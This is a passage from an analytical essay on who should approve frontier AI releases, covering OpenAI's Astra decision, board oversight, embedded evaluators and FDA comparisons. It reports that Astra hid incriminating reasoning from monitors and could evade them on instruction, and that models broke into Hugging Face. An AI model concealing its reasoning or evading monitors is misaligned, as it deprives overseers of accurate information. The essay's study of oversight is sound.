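OpenAI's hardest known release decision came three months after Kolter testified. On 7 August 2026, the company determined that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, partly because of this finding and partly because other models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was the company's first Critical model and declared the safeguards sufficient for release. The public got access two days later, less than four weeks after the first finding.

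The Preparedness Framework specified no safeguards for a Critical model. It called for a halt to further development until OpenAI had specified some, and OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Instead, the company worked out Astra's safeguards in the same weeks it was deciding whether to release the model. Not For Private Gain calls them improvised. The safeguards may still have been good, but the approver had no earlier standard to judge them by, even though the SSC was supposed to have approved such standards in advance.

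It isn't clear who that approver was. OpenAI wrote "we believe" in its 1 September announcement and didn't name the approver there or in the safety overview it published at launch. According to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a TechCrunch report republished in Ukrainian, the SSC has the final say on releases such as Astra. If so, the directors probably approved Astra, but OpenAI's announcements don't mention a vote.

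They would have faced evidence that was hard to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read, and that it could sometimes evade those monitors when testers told it to. Fewer warnings could therefore mean better behaviour, better concealment or both.

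Another test partly avoids this problem because it measured what the models did. OpenAI gave both models very hard hacking tasks and placed bait in the surrounding systems. The older model, running without its usual safeguards, went for the bait in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. This is good evidence, though a model that recognised the bait as a test might also have left it alone.

A director has to know enough to ask which of the results depend on the monitors. Kolter and Paul Christiano presumably do. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later advised the US government on testing AI models, but he did not join the committee until 9 September, six days after the launch.

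Later in September, OpenAI did hold back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it said "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026).

### Directors who sit on both boards

*OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the agreements, found that nine of the 11 directors of OpenAI's nonprofit also sit on the board of the company they are supposed to oversee. The exceptions are Kolter and Christiano. The attorneys general had required a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board, and OpenAI met this requirement about six weeks before the deadline. The OpenAI Foundation announced that Christiano would be only a non-voting observer on the company's board, although Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he had joined both boards.

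The overlap's one advantage is that directors who attend the company's meetings hear about its plans early. But when the same person is responsible for both the company's success and stopping its product, the separation between the boards is mostly formal. Every member of the SSC other than Kolter and Christiano must be one of the directors who sit on both boards.

Some directors also have interests in companies that do business with OpenAI. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, an OpenAI partner. D'Angelo, who was on the SSC in 2024, holds shares in the chipmaker Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI. Two directors appointed in July 2026 run companies that are large enough customers for OpenAI to feature them on its website. These interests make it harder for the public to trust a committee that works in private, though they don't show that anyone voted badly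 on a model, and a director with a stake in a supplier might still be careful.

Moving directors to the nonprofit's board wouldn't entirely remove the financial pressure, because the nonprofit's stake in the company is worth close to $200 billion. A delay that lowers the company's value reduces what the nonprofit can spend on its charitable work. A director could argue in good faith that a richer foundation serves the mission better, and the rule to consider only the mission doesn't clearly exclude that argument.

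In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that outsiders should judge every developer by behaviour and results they can verify. Outsiders can't yet judge the SSC's decisions this way.

### Who works for the committee

The SSC's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone to help them oversee the company. The nonprofit had hired people to make grants but had not appointed a chief executive. The SSC may have staff the public doesn't know about. But when a lawyer in *Musk v. Altman* asked Taylor whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, he indicated that it didn't and called it a "grantmaking organization". He said the company was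 the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

I think this is a more serious weakness than the overlap between the boards. A director with no other ties to OpenAI would still depend on management's summaries if nobody outside management had time to read the test results. A few full-time analysts, paid by the nonprofit and able to see the original data, would strengthen the board without replacing any directors. The agreements already oblige the company to provide such people free of charge.

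The committee's usual sources inside the company have also changed. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that, at the end of July, OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the report and added OpenAI's denial that the team had been disbanded.

Both accounts describe much the same arrangement, in which senior staff in existing teams each take responsibility for a subject such as biology or cybersecurity. They differ mostly on whether this still counts as a team. OpenAI added that these staff all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The team's former leader, Dylan Scandinaro, moved to work on AI that improves itself.

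TNW points out that experts who sit beside the engineers may well learn of problems sooner. The drawback for the directors is that fewer people can tell them how the different dangers compare, and the person best placed to do so is an executive. The SSC could deal with this by regularly hearing from each subject's lead without other managers present.

Two documents that would help outsiders judge the arrangement are also missing. OpenAI promised on 18 August to revise the Preparedness Framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewriting had begun. In November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which explains its safeguards, but no new version of the framework seems to have appeared by early December. The company must also publish an annual report on progress towards its mission. The first was due around the end of October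 2026, a year after the restructuring, and there was no sign of it by early December.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic tried to make its directors more independent by changing who elects them. Under the design it published in 2023, the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) serve one-year terms and choose their own successors after consulting the company. The trust elects a growing share of the board, reaching a majority within four years. It chose its first director, the software executive Jay Kreps, in 2024, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. Christiano was one of the first five trustees, so he has now served on the oversight bodies of both companies.

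The trustees can block a deployment only when the case for it rests heavily on comparisons with competitors' models. Otherwise, they depend on the directors they elect, who can replace the chief executive but have no routine vote on launches.

OpenAI has given its committee a stronger power than Anthropic has given its board, but most of the committee's members are directors who also serve the company. Anthropic took more care over who chooses its directors but gave them less to decide. A board chosen the way Anthropic's is, with OpenAI's power to halt releases, would be better than either if it also had its own staff.

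Shareholders can also weaken the trust. Under the 2023 design, a large enough majority can change its powers without the trustees' consent, and the required majority rises as the trust gains board seats. Anthropic included this as a safeguard in case the trust worked badly. But it lets investors overrule the trust that is meant to resist them, so the trust is weakest when a delay would cost them the most money.

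The company's public listing in November 2026 makes this clause more important because it brings in shareholders who never agreed to put the mission first. Anyone assessing the trust should check how large a majority the company's current charter requires, which classes of shares count towards it, and whether founders and early investors hold enough votes to reach or block it. A large block of votes held by the founders would protect the trust from the stock market but leave it dependent on the executives it oversees.

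### What boards do in ordinary companies

Boards rarely let outsiders see how they make decisions, but Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2013), in *What Do Boards Really Do?*, were able to study the minutes of board and committee meetings at 11 Israeli companies in which the government held a substantial stake. For each issue, they recorded what management had proposed and what the directors did about it.

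| What happened | Frequency |
|---|---|
| The board saw only one option | 99% of issues |
| The board disagreed with the chief executive | 2.5% of issues |
| The board asked for more information or an update | 8% of issues |
| The board took an initiative of its own | 8.1% of issues |
| The board did at least one of the last three | 63% of meetings |

At that rate, a board that considered ten models a year would oppose the chief executive about once every four years. The low figure doesn't prove that directors were passive. A chief executive who expects the board to object will drop or improve a plan beforehand, and directors may raise doubts in phone calls that aren't recorded in the minutes. In most meetings, the directors also did something other than agree.

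The sample is small, and directors at partly state-owned companies in one country may behave differently from those at an AI developer. Most business decisions also pose far less risk to strangers than deploying a dangerous model does. Still, Kolter's account of the SSC fits the pattern, with a few formal objections and many more requests for information.

The 99% is the most worrying number for anyone who wants a board to approve AI deployments. Directors who see a single proposal can only accept it or oppose management, and most will accept. AI deployments usually have alternatives, as Anthropic showed when it gave the public a filtered model and trusted partners a less restricted one. A board could refuse to consider any high-risk launch until management had worked out at least two versions, such as a full release and a limited one, with the remaining risk and the consequences of delay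 for each. Directors could then choose the more cautious version as an ordinary decision, without having to defy the chief executive.

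## Giving the decision to an independent body

Directors who ask for a safer launch still depend on the company that built the model to provide it. For medicines, the United States takes the decision away from the company. A manufacturer can't sell a new drug there until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a federal agency, approves it. The manufacturer has to show that the drug is safe and that it works, so weak evidence keeps a drug off the market. On the night before the Challenger launch, engineers had to show that launching was unsafe, and the launch went ahead because their evidence was judged too weak.

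AI companies now have outside examiners too, but these examiners can't approve or refuse a launch. Staff from independent research groups work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, where they test models, read internal records and publish what they find.

### Who decides at the FDA

Career reviewers, who keep their jobs when the government changes, do most of the review. They include doctors, statisticians and chemists, and they reanalyse the company's trial data instead of relying on its summary. The head of the responsible office or division normally signs the approval.

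For difficult cases, the agency can also consult an advisory committee of outside experts, most of them academics and practising doctors. The committee meets in public and votes on questions the agency wrote, but the agency doesn't have to follow the vote.

The FDA's reviewers work under a commissioner, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms, and the commissioner reports to the secretary of health. The law gives the secretary the power to approve drugs, and the secretary delegates it down to the reviewers' managers. By custom, political leaders leave decisions about individual drugs to the career staff, but they can take a decision back. In 2011 the secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, overruled the FDA when it wanted to let girls under 17 buy an emergency contraceptive without a prescription.

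In *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making on Prescription Drugs*, Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023) measured how often the FDA followed its advisory committees' votes at meetings from 2010 to 2021. When a committee voted in favour of a new drug, the FDA approved it in 142 of 147 cases (97%). When a committee voted against, the FDA withheld approval in 40 of 60 cases (67%).

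The agency therefore went against a third of the negative votes and almost none of the positive ones. In these cases the FDA was more willing to approve than its outside experts were, although people often accuse regulators of excessive caution. The figures are weaker evidence of the committees' influence, because the agency chooses which drugs to send to a committee and writes much of what the members read. The two may agree because they started from the same analysis.

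### Aducanumab

The best-known overruling concerned aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. In March 2019 Biogen stopped two large trials because an interim analysis predicted they would fail. Later data suggested that a high dose had slightly slowed patients' decline in one trial but not in the other.

In November 2020 the FDA asked its advisory committee whether the better trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members said no, one was uncertain and nobody said yes. The FDA's own statistical reviewers also objected.

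The agency approved the drug anyway in June 2021, on different grounds. Under a procedure called accelerated approval, a drug for a serious disease can qualify if it has an effect that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. Aducanumab cleared deposits of a protein called amyloid from the brain, and the FDA accepted this as such an effect, though it had not asked the committee to vote on that argument. Three committee members resigned, including Aaron Kesselheim, one of the researchers who later measured how often the FDA follows committee votes.

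The decision was easier to defend than the vote suggests. Patients had few alternatives, and a later drug that also clears amyloid modestly slowed decline in a large trial. But congressional investigators concluded in 2022 that the approval process was "rife with irregularities", and criticised the unusually close collaboration between FDA staff and Biogen, which included a joint briefing document for the committee. Biogen announced in 2024 that it was abandoning the drug.

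FDA officials had no shares in Biogen and would get no bonus from the launch, but having no financial stake didn't guarantee that they would keep their distance from the company. The agency also changed its standard for approval after its advisers said the drug had failed the first one. An AI regulator could do the same by accepting a new kind of safety argument late in a review. If it had to put the new argument to its advisers before deciding, outsiders would at least know what the advisers thought of it.

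### Who may sign an approval

Disputes in 2025 and 2026 showed how much the FDA's independence depends on custom. In 2025 then-commissioner Marty Makary introduced vouchers that promised some companies a decision on their drugs within one or two months, whereas a normal review takes most of a year. A panel of senior officials would discuss and vote on these drugs.

According to the Associated Press, which cited unnamed sources, it was unclear who had the legal authority to sign the approvals. The head of the FDA's drug centre declined to sign them. After he left the agency over an unrelated matter, a deputy commissioner was due to take over the task, but she also declined after looking into the legal implications. The task then passed to a less senior official.

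Leaders can also block a product. In February 2026 Vinay Prasad, the head of the FDA's vaccine centre, signed a letter refusing to review a flu vaccine from Moderna. About a week later the agency agreed to review it.

A required signature is a stronger check than it looks, because someone has to certify personally that a product meets the standard, and that person can refuse. The check fails if leaders can keep looking until they find someone willing to sign. A law on AI approvals should therefore name the office that signs. The law could also require any more senior official who takes over a decision to sign personally and publish the reasons along with the reviewers' original recommendation.

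### METR's staff at Anthropic

AI companies used to give outside testers access mainly to finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. A dangerous model can do damage inside the company months before the public sees it, and much of the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a tester can't judge from the model alone. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, points out that the Hugging Face break-in arose long before the stage of development at which such tests take place.

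An embedded evaluator works inside the company. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had started giving METR staff almost the same access as an employee. The company explained that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Outsiders who see the private evidence can tell the public whether it supports the company's conclusions.

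Six METR employees have desks and equipment in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in categories agreed beforehand, and it decides which passages fall into them.

When Anthropic made this announcement, METR was already working on a large assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR's staff held about 15 interviews with Anthropic employees and examined internal data on computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic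 was probably improving its models at around twice the earlier rate, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

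That right is valuable because, without it, readers would mistake the published evidence for the whole case. But METR also reports that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, and readers can't choose between them without seeing it. The public now has to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's, which is an improvement only if METR is more independent.

### OpenAI's four assessors

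OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September 2026 that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access". Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations. The table draws on their announcements and on the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
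| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six staff for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and publishes some findings |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it | Sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
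| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation | Six weeks, unpaid, with no published results on models used only inside OpenAI |

These terms give outsiders much less freedom than an employee has. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves individual Transluce staff members and decides on each request for more access. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

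Conversations with employees are especially restricted. Apollo can publish what it learns from them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who objected that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. She said employees "tell you what you're missing".

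OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. That is reasonable for a first attempt, but an engineer with a serious worry may want to contact an outsider without the company knowing, and the rule removes that option. Some Boeing employees who represented the FAA were similarly afraid to report pressure.

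OpenAI will let Transluce study at least one model that only OpenAI's staff use, but won't let it publish results about that model. If Apollo is right that some of the worst dangers arise before release, Transluce may find its most important evidence in the model it can't discuss publicly.

Transluce will give its unredacted report to the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. Transluce can also take disagreements about access directly to the committee. An outside report could help the committee's directors more than it helps the public, if it arrives before they have to decide.

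### When Anthropic must seek an outside review

Embedded evaluators work at Anthropic by invitation. Separately, the company's Responsible Scaling Policy requires an outside review if a risk report covers a model past the threshold for automated research and the public version is too heavily redacted for readers to judge the risk. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that a report is too heavily redacted. The trust can also request a review when neither condition applies.

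Anthropic chooses the reviewer after consulting its board, and the trust must approve the choice. The reviewing organisation, the people who conduct the review and their superiors can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. Those people also can't be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at the company. Several organisations can share the work, as long as every section has an outside reader.

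The reviewers receive a nearly complete report and comment publicly on its evidence, its reasoning and the redactions. They must not disclose confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

The review can easily come too late to affect a launch. If the executives approve a report on 1 March and send it to the board the same day, the reviewers might receive it on 8 March. Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days, so their comments would be due by 7 April, but the policy doesn't require the company to wait until then. Anthropic wants to move towards finishing the review before the board and the trust see the report, and may require this later, but the executives would still make the decision.

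An earlier review shows how the power to refuse would have mattered. METR (2026) examined a report in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion. The argument relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone.

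METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because further evidence had appeared since the model's release. An approver with the same file before the release wouldn't have had that evidence. Under the FDA's burden of proof, the approver should have sent the file back, even though the model turned out to be as safe as Anthropic claimed. METR could only publish its criticism in May, when people were already using the model.

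Publishing can still have an effect. Anthropic prepared changes to its report in response to METR's criticism. Anthropic also announced that it had met the threshold for automated research five days after METR's November review, but it had already warned that this might happen soon, so the review may have had little to do with the announcement.

### Who pays and who can end the access

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it access and free use of their models. Donors fund METR, so no AI company can threaten its staff's salaries. METR's *Updates* reports that METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026.

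Goodfire's position is less clear. OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned OpenAI down. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work at OpenAI looks much like contract work. The refusal suggests Goodfire values its independence, but a company that might be for sale has a reason to stay on good terms with a possible buyer.

Industry funding doesn't necessarily compromise an approver's independence. Fees from drug companies cover roughly two-thirds of the FDA's budget for reviewing medicines. The law sets the fees, and a company pays whether or not the agency approves its drug, so it can't punish a refusal by withholding payment. The industry influences the agency mainly when the fees are renegotiated every five years, because it can then press for shorter review deadlines.

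For AI evaluators, access matters more than money. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the bank examiners who work permanently inside large banks. But bank examiners have a legal right to be there, so the bank can't remove them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and that METR has too few staff to check the company properly. He also quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its employees have strong social ties to AI company staff and that it shares a research centre with some of them. He argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

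His argument about access is the stronger one. METR has published uncomfortable findings about Anthropic despite their social ties, which counts against the idea that friendship silences it. But nobody outside can tell what METR would have published without those ties, and Anthropic's rules on personal relationships don't cover friends or former colleagues. Losing access would be a more direct punishment. The threat of bad publicity deters a company from expelling METR in calm times, but might not during a race with a competitor. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has set a target date of 15 December 2026 for a proposal on how governments could support embedded evaluators' funding, access and independence.

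Few organisations could replace METR. It has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on trial assessments, so it can compare companies, which no insider can do. But a blind spot in its methods could affect every assessment. Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, has also said that evaluators use inconsistent methods and that their results are hard to compare. Evaluators also have to test the software around a model, because good software can make a weaker model outperform a stronger one.

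Each outsider with access is also another target for thieves. In 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used for publicly available models, and later probed its systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. An official approver would hold secrets from every developer, so it would need security at least as good as theirs.

### Protecting an agency from the president

A government agency would solve the problem of access, since a company couldn't expel it. But the president might be able to dismiss the agency's head.

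The FDA's commissioner has never had legal protection against this. Congress tried to give more independence to bodies such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. Its members serve fixed terms, and the statute lets the president remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Supreme Court upheld that limit in 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*.

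In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner, without alleging any of those faults, and she sued. The Supreme Court let her removal stand in September while it considered the case, *Trump v. Slaughter*. In December it heard arguments on whether to overrule the 1935 decision, and most of the conservative justices sounded sympathetic to the president.

The final opinion in that case is the starting point for anyone drafting a law to create an AI agency. Even on a favourable reading, job protection for the agency's members would be an unwise basis for its independence. During 2025 the Court also let the president remove members of labour relations and product safety boards while those members' lawsuits continued. It suggested that the Federal Reserve, the central bank, was a special case because of its unusual structure and history, which a new AI regulator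 couldn't claim to share.

Other protections are possible even if the president can dismiss the agency's head. Congress could fund the agency through fees that the president doesn't control from year to year, and require it to publish the career reviewers' recommendation with every decision. A president could still replace the head with someone more compliant, but the new head would have to overrule the reviewers publicly, and a court could ask for the reasons.

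A private body would be outside the president's direct control, but it would need to get its authority from either the companies or the law. Companies could withdraw any authority they gave it. If the authority came from the law, the government would have to decide which private bodies qualify, and could use that decision to put pressure on them.

### What an outside approver costs

An independent approver removes the conflict of interest in the earlier example. That conflict made the company willing to launch with up to a 20% chance of harm, when it should have waited if the chance was above 2%.

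A regulator can have the opposite bias, because the public blames it for disasters it allowed but rarely notices useful products it delayed. Suppose it counts the whole harm but only a tenth of the loss from delay. The harm then looks 500 times as bad as the delay, instead of 50 times. The regulator will hold back any launch with a chance of harm above 0.2%, including those between 0.2% and 2% that would benefit society as a whole.

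Economists have tried to measure the harm caused by delays in approving medicines. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge fees in return for meeting deadlines, and reviews became faster. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that the earlier access saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. Their extreme upper limit for the loss from drugs later withdrawn as unsafe was about 56,000 years. On those figures, the FDA's slower, more cautious reviews had lost more years of life than they saved.

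The result doesn't carry over directly to AI. A bad drug mostly harms the patients who take it, and the FDA can withdraw it once doctors report problems. A model that helps someone start an epidemic harms people who never used it, and withdrawing the model doesn't undo that harm. More delay is worth accepting when mistakes spread faster and are harder to reverse.

Speed is still a serious problem. The FDA aims to finish a standard review of a new drug about ten months after accepting the application. Anthropic replaced Claude Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 after 12 weeks, so a review that long would finish after the product was obsolete. Companies might respond to slow reviews by submitting fewer, larger upgrades, or by using new models internally for longer, where a body that approves only public releases wouldn't review them.

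Outsiders also know less than the people who built the model. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic took about six person-months of work and covered a single question. A regulator assessing biology, cybersecurity and misalignment risks for several companies would need many more experts, and the companies could offer them higher salaries.

Embedded evaluators could reduce both the delay and the gap in knowledge if they worked for the approver. Having followed a model since training, they would already know it when the company applied to release it. They would have to rotate between companies, since aducanumab shows the risk of reviewers working too closely with the firm they are reviewing. The approver could also review only models at the highest level of risk, and work to a deadline. If the deadline passed without a decision, the launch should wait, but the approver should have to explain publicly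 what evidence was missing.

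## Giving the decision to elected officials

Legislators give an independent agency its powers and decide how much risk it may accept, so the people an AI system could harm have an indirect say in what the agency does. They would have a more direct say if elected officials approved individual systems themselves, or gave the job to ministers and department heads whom an elected leader can dismiss.

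The case for letting elected officials decide is that the people who would bear most of the harm from a disaster can vote out a government but can't dismiss a company's directors. Reasonable people also disagree about how much danger to accept in return for useful products, and elections are the usual way to settle such disagreements.

The threat of losing office affects a decision only if voters know who made it and learn how it turned out before they next vote. They must also care about it enough to change their vote, which also depends on taxes, hospitals and other issues. The electorate is also smaller than the population at risk. An American official who approves a dangerous model also endangers people in Brazil and India, who can't vote in US elections.

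### What politicians and appointed experts work for

*Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (Alesina and Tabellini, 2007) models which tasks suit elected politicians and which suit appointed officials. In the model, politicians want re-election, so their results have to satisfy voters, while appointed officials want a reputation for talent because it leads to better jobs. Results depend on talent and effort, and nobody knows beforehand how much talent a politician or official has for the task.

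In a simple version of the model, luck matters too, and voters re-elect a politician whose result beats what they would expect from an average one. A little more effort then raises her chance of re-election by about 0.4 divided by the spread (standard deviation) of results. The appointed official benefits only to the extent that observers credit a good result to talent. The share they credit is the variance of talent divided by the total variance. The spreads in this table are invented:

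| Spread of talent | Spread of luck | Politician's gain from a unit of effort | Appointed official's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

The last two columns use different units, so figures can be compared only within a column. In the second row, where people are less sure who has the talent for the task, the appointed official has more reason to work hard and the politician has less. Alesina and Tabellini therefore favour appointed officials for technical tasks where ability matters more than effort, or where it is very uncertain whether the decision-maker has the ability. For tasks that redistribute money, the better choice depends on how the appointed official can be instructed, but politicians will prefer to keep those tasks whichever choice is better.

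Judging the safety of a frontier model is a technical task, but the third row gives reason for caution. If disasters are rare, a careless approver can be lucky for years, so results reveal little about talent. Both officials then have less reason to try, especially the appointed one. Whoever supervises an AI agency should therefore judge it by the quality of its reviews rather than wait for a catastrophe.

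*The Politician and the Judge* (Maskin and Tirole, 2004) models the danger that an elected official will choose a popular option she knows is wrong. The official picks one of two options and knows which is better for the public. The public thinks the popular option has probability *p* of being better. A share π of officials want what is best for the public, and the rest want the opposite. If an official values staying in office enough, she chooses the popular option even if she knows it is worse, so she is right with probability *p*. In her last term she has no election to win, so she chooses what she wants and is right with probability π.

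Over two terms, this politician makes *p* + π correct decisions on average. An appointed official who never faces voters makes 2π, and a public that decides by referendum makes 2*p*. If *p* is 0.6 and π is 0.8, the totals are 1.4, 1.6 and 1.2. Unless *p* and π are equal, the total for a politician who panders falls between the other two, so either the appointed official or the referendum would do better.

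Politicians who care less about holding office follow their own view from the start, so voters learn something about them from their decisions. Voters then replace those who chose the unpopular option. With the same numbers, the share of correct decisions in the second term rises from 80% to 83%. The gain is small because voters also replace some politicians who were right.

Maskin and Tirole conclude that unelected officials are most useful when voters know little about which option is better, when finding out is difficult or expensive, and when results are slow to appear. They also see a case for unelected officials where a majority might harm a minority. The first three conditions fit the approval of a frontier AI model well. However, Maskin and Tirole assume that one option is better for the public, and part of the disagreement over AI is about what counts as better.

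### Voters reward relief more than prevention

Officials get little credit for disasters they prevent. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared county-level votes in US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending on natural disasters. The president's party gained votes where the government had spent more on disaster relief. Spending on preparedness had no detectable effect on votes, although Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar prevented about $15 of future damage.

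Voters can reward governments generously for disaster relief. When the Elbe flooded in 2002, a few weeks before an election, the German government responded quickly. Bechtel and Hainmueller (2011) estimated in *How Lasting Is Voter Gratitude?* that the response added 7 percentage points to the governing party's share of the vote in the affected areas. A quarter of that gain remained at the next election, three years later.

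Neither study was an experiment, and neither was about AI. But a politician who approves AI systems faces a similar and probably worse problem. Preparedness spending creates jobs and buildings, whereas a delayed launch leaves voters without a product they wanted and gives them no sign of the harm they avoided. A politician who approves the launch can also hope to get credit later by responding well if the system fails.

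### Robodebt

Australian ministers approved Robodebt, an automated system that looked for welfare overpayments and ran unlawfully for more than four years. Benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office had annual figures. The Department of Human Services divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight.

Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits. The system spread the annual income of A$26,000 evenly, counting A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those with no earnings. It could then demand repayment of benefits the person had been fully entitled to. From 2016 the department automated most of this work, and recipients had to prove that they owed nothing, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

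Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, took the proposal to the cabinet in early 2015. A few months earlier, lawyers in his department had advised that averaging income in this way was inconsistent with the law. An early brief to Morrison indicated that the law would have to change, but the cabinet papers stated that it would not. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found in its *Report* (2023) that Morrison should have asked why the advice had changed, and that by not asking he had allowed the cabinet to be misled. Morrison rejected the finding and said he had relied on his officials.

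The government went years without asking its Solicitor-General whether the scheme was lawful. In 2018 an outside law firm drafted advice that it was unlawful, but the department never had the draft finalised. The Solicitor-General reached the same conclusion in September 2019. In November the government stopped relying on averaging and conceded a test case brought by one of the people it had pursued. By then it had collected about A$751 million from roughly 381,000 people. The Commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

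No minister lost office over the scheme. Morrison became prime minister in 2018 and won the 2019 election while it was still running. His government lost power in 2022, but that election was also about many other issues. Two other ministers responsible for the scheme, Alan Tudge and Stuart Robert, had left parliament by the time the Commission reported. Robert told the Commission that he had defended the scheme publicly despite his private doubts, because ministers are expected to support cabinet decisions. That convention hides the information voters would need to hold a particular minister responsible.

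The Australian Public Service Commission announced in 2024 that 12 current and former officials, including two former heads of the department, had broken the public service's code of conduct 97 times. Those still working for the government received penalties such as fines and demotions, but none lost their job. The National Anti-Corruption Commission first declined to investigate six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it, but said in February 2025 that it would. Taxpayers have paid for the compensation, including another A$475 million that the government agreed to in 2025.

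Robodebt fits Maskin and Tirole's warning about minorities. The people it harmed were a small part of the electorate, many other voters had little sympathy for them, and each of them at first saw only their own debt. A court case stopped the scheme after two elections had not. The scheme also undermines the idea that senior approval guarantees careful review, because the cabinet approved it without seeing the key legal advice.

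### England's exam grades

In 2020, English voters forced the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, to give up a grading algorithm in four days. The government had cancelled school exams because of the pandemic, and Williamson had directed the exams regulator, Ofqual, to produce grades that kept national results similar to those of earlier years. Ofqual's algorithm used each school's past results and its teachers' ranking of their pupils, so a strong pupil could lose a grade because earlier pupils at the same school had done poorly.

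On 13 August, A-level students, most of them aged 18, received their results. The algorithm had lowered 39% of the grades teachers proposed. Classes of five or fewer mostly kept their teachers' grades, which favoured private schools because they have more small classes. Students protested, and members of Williamson's party complained. On 17 August the government and Ofqual abandoned the algorithm and let students keep the teacher's grade if it was higher.

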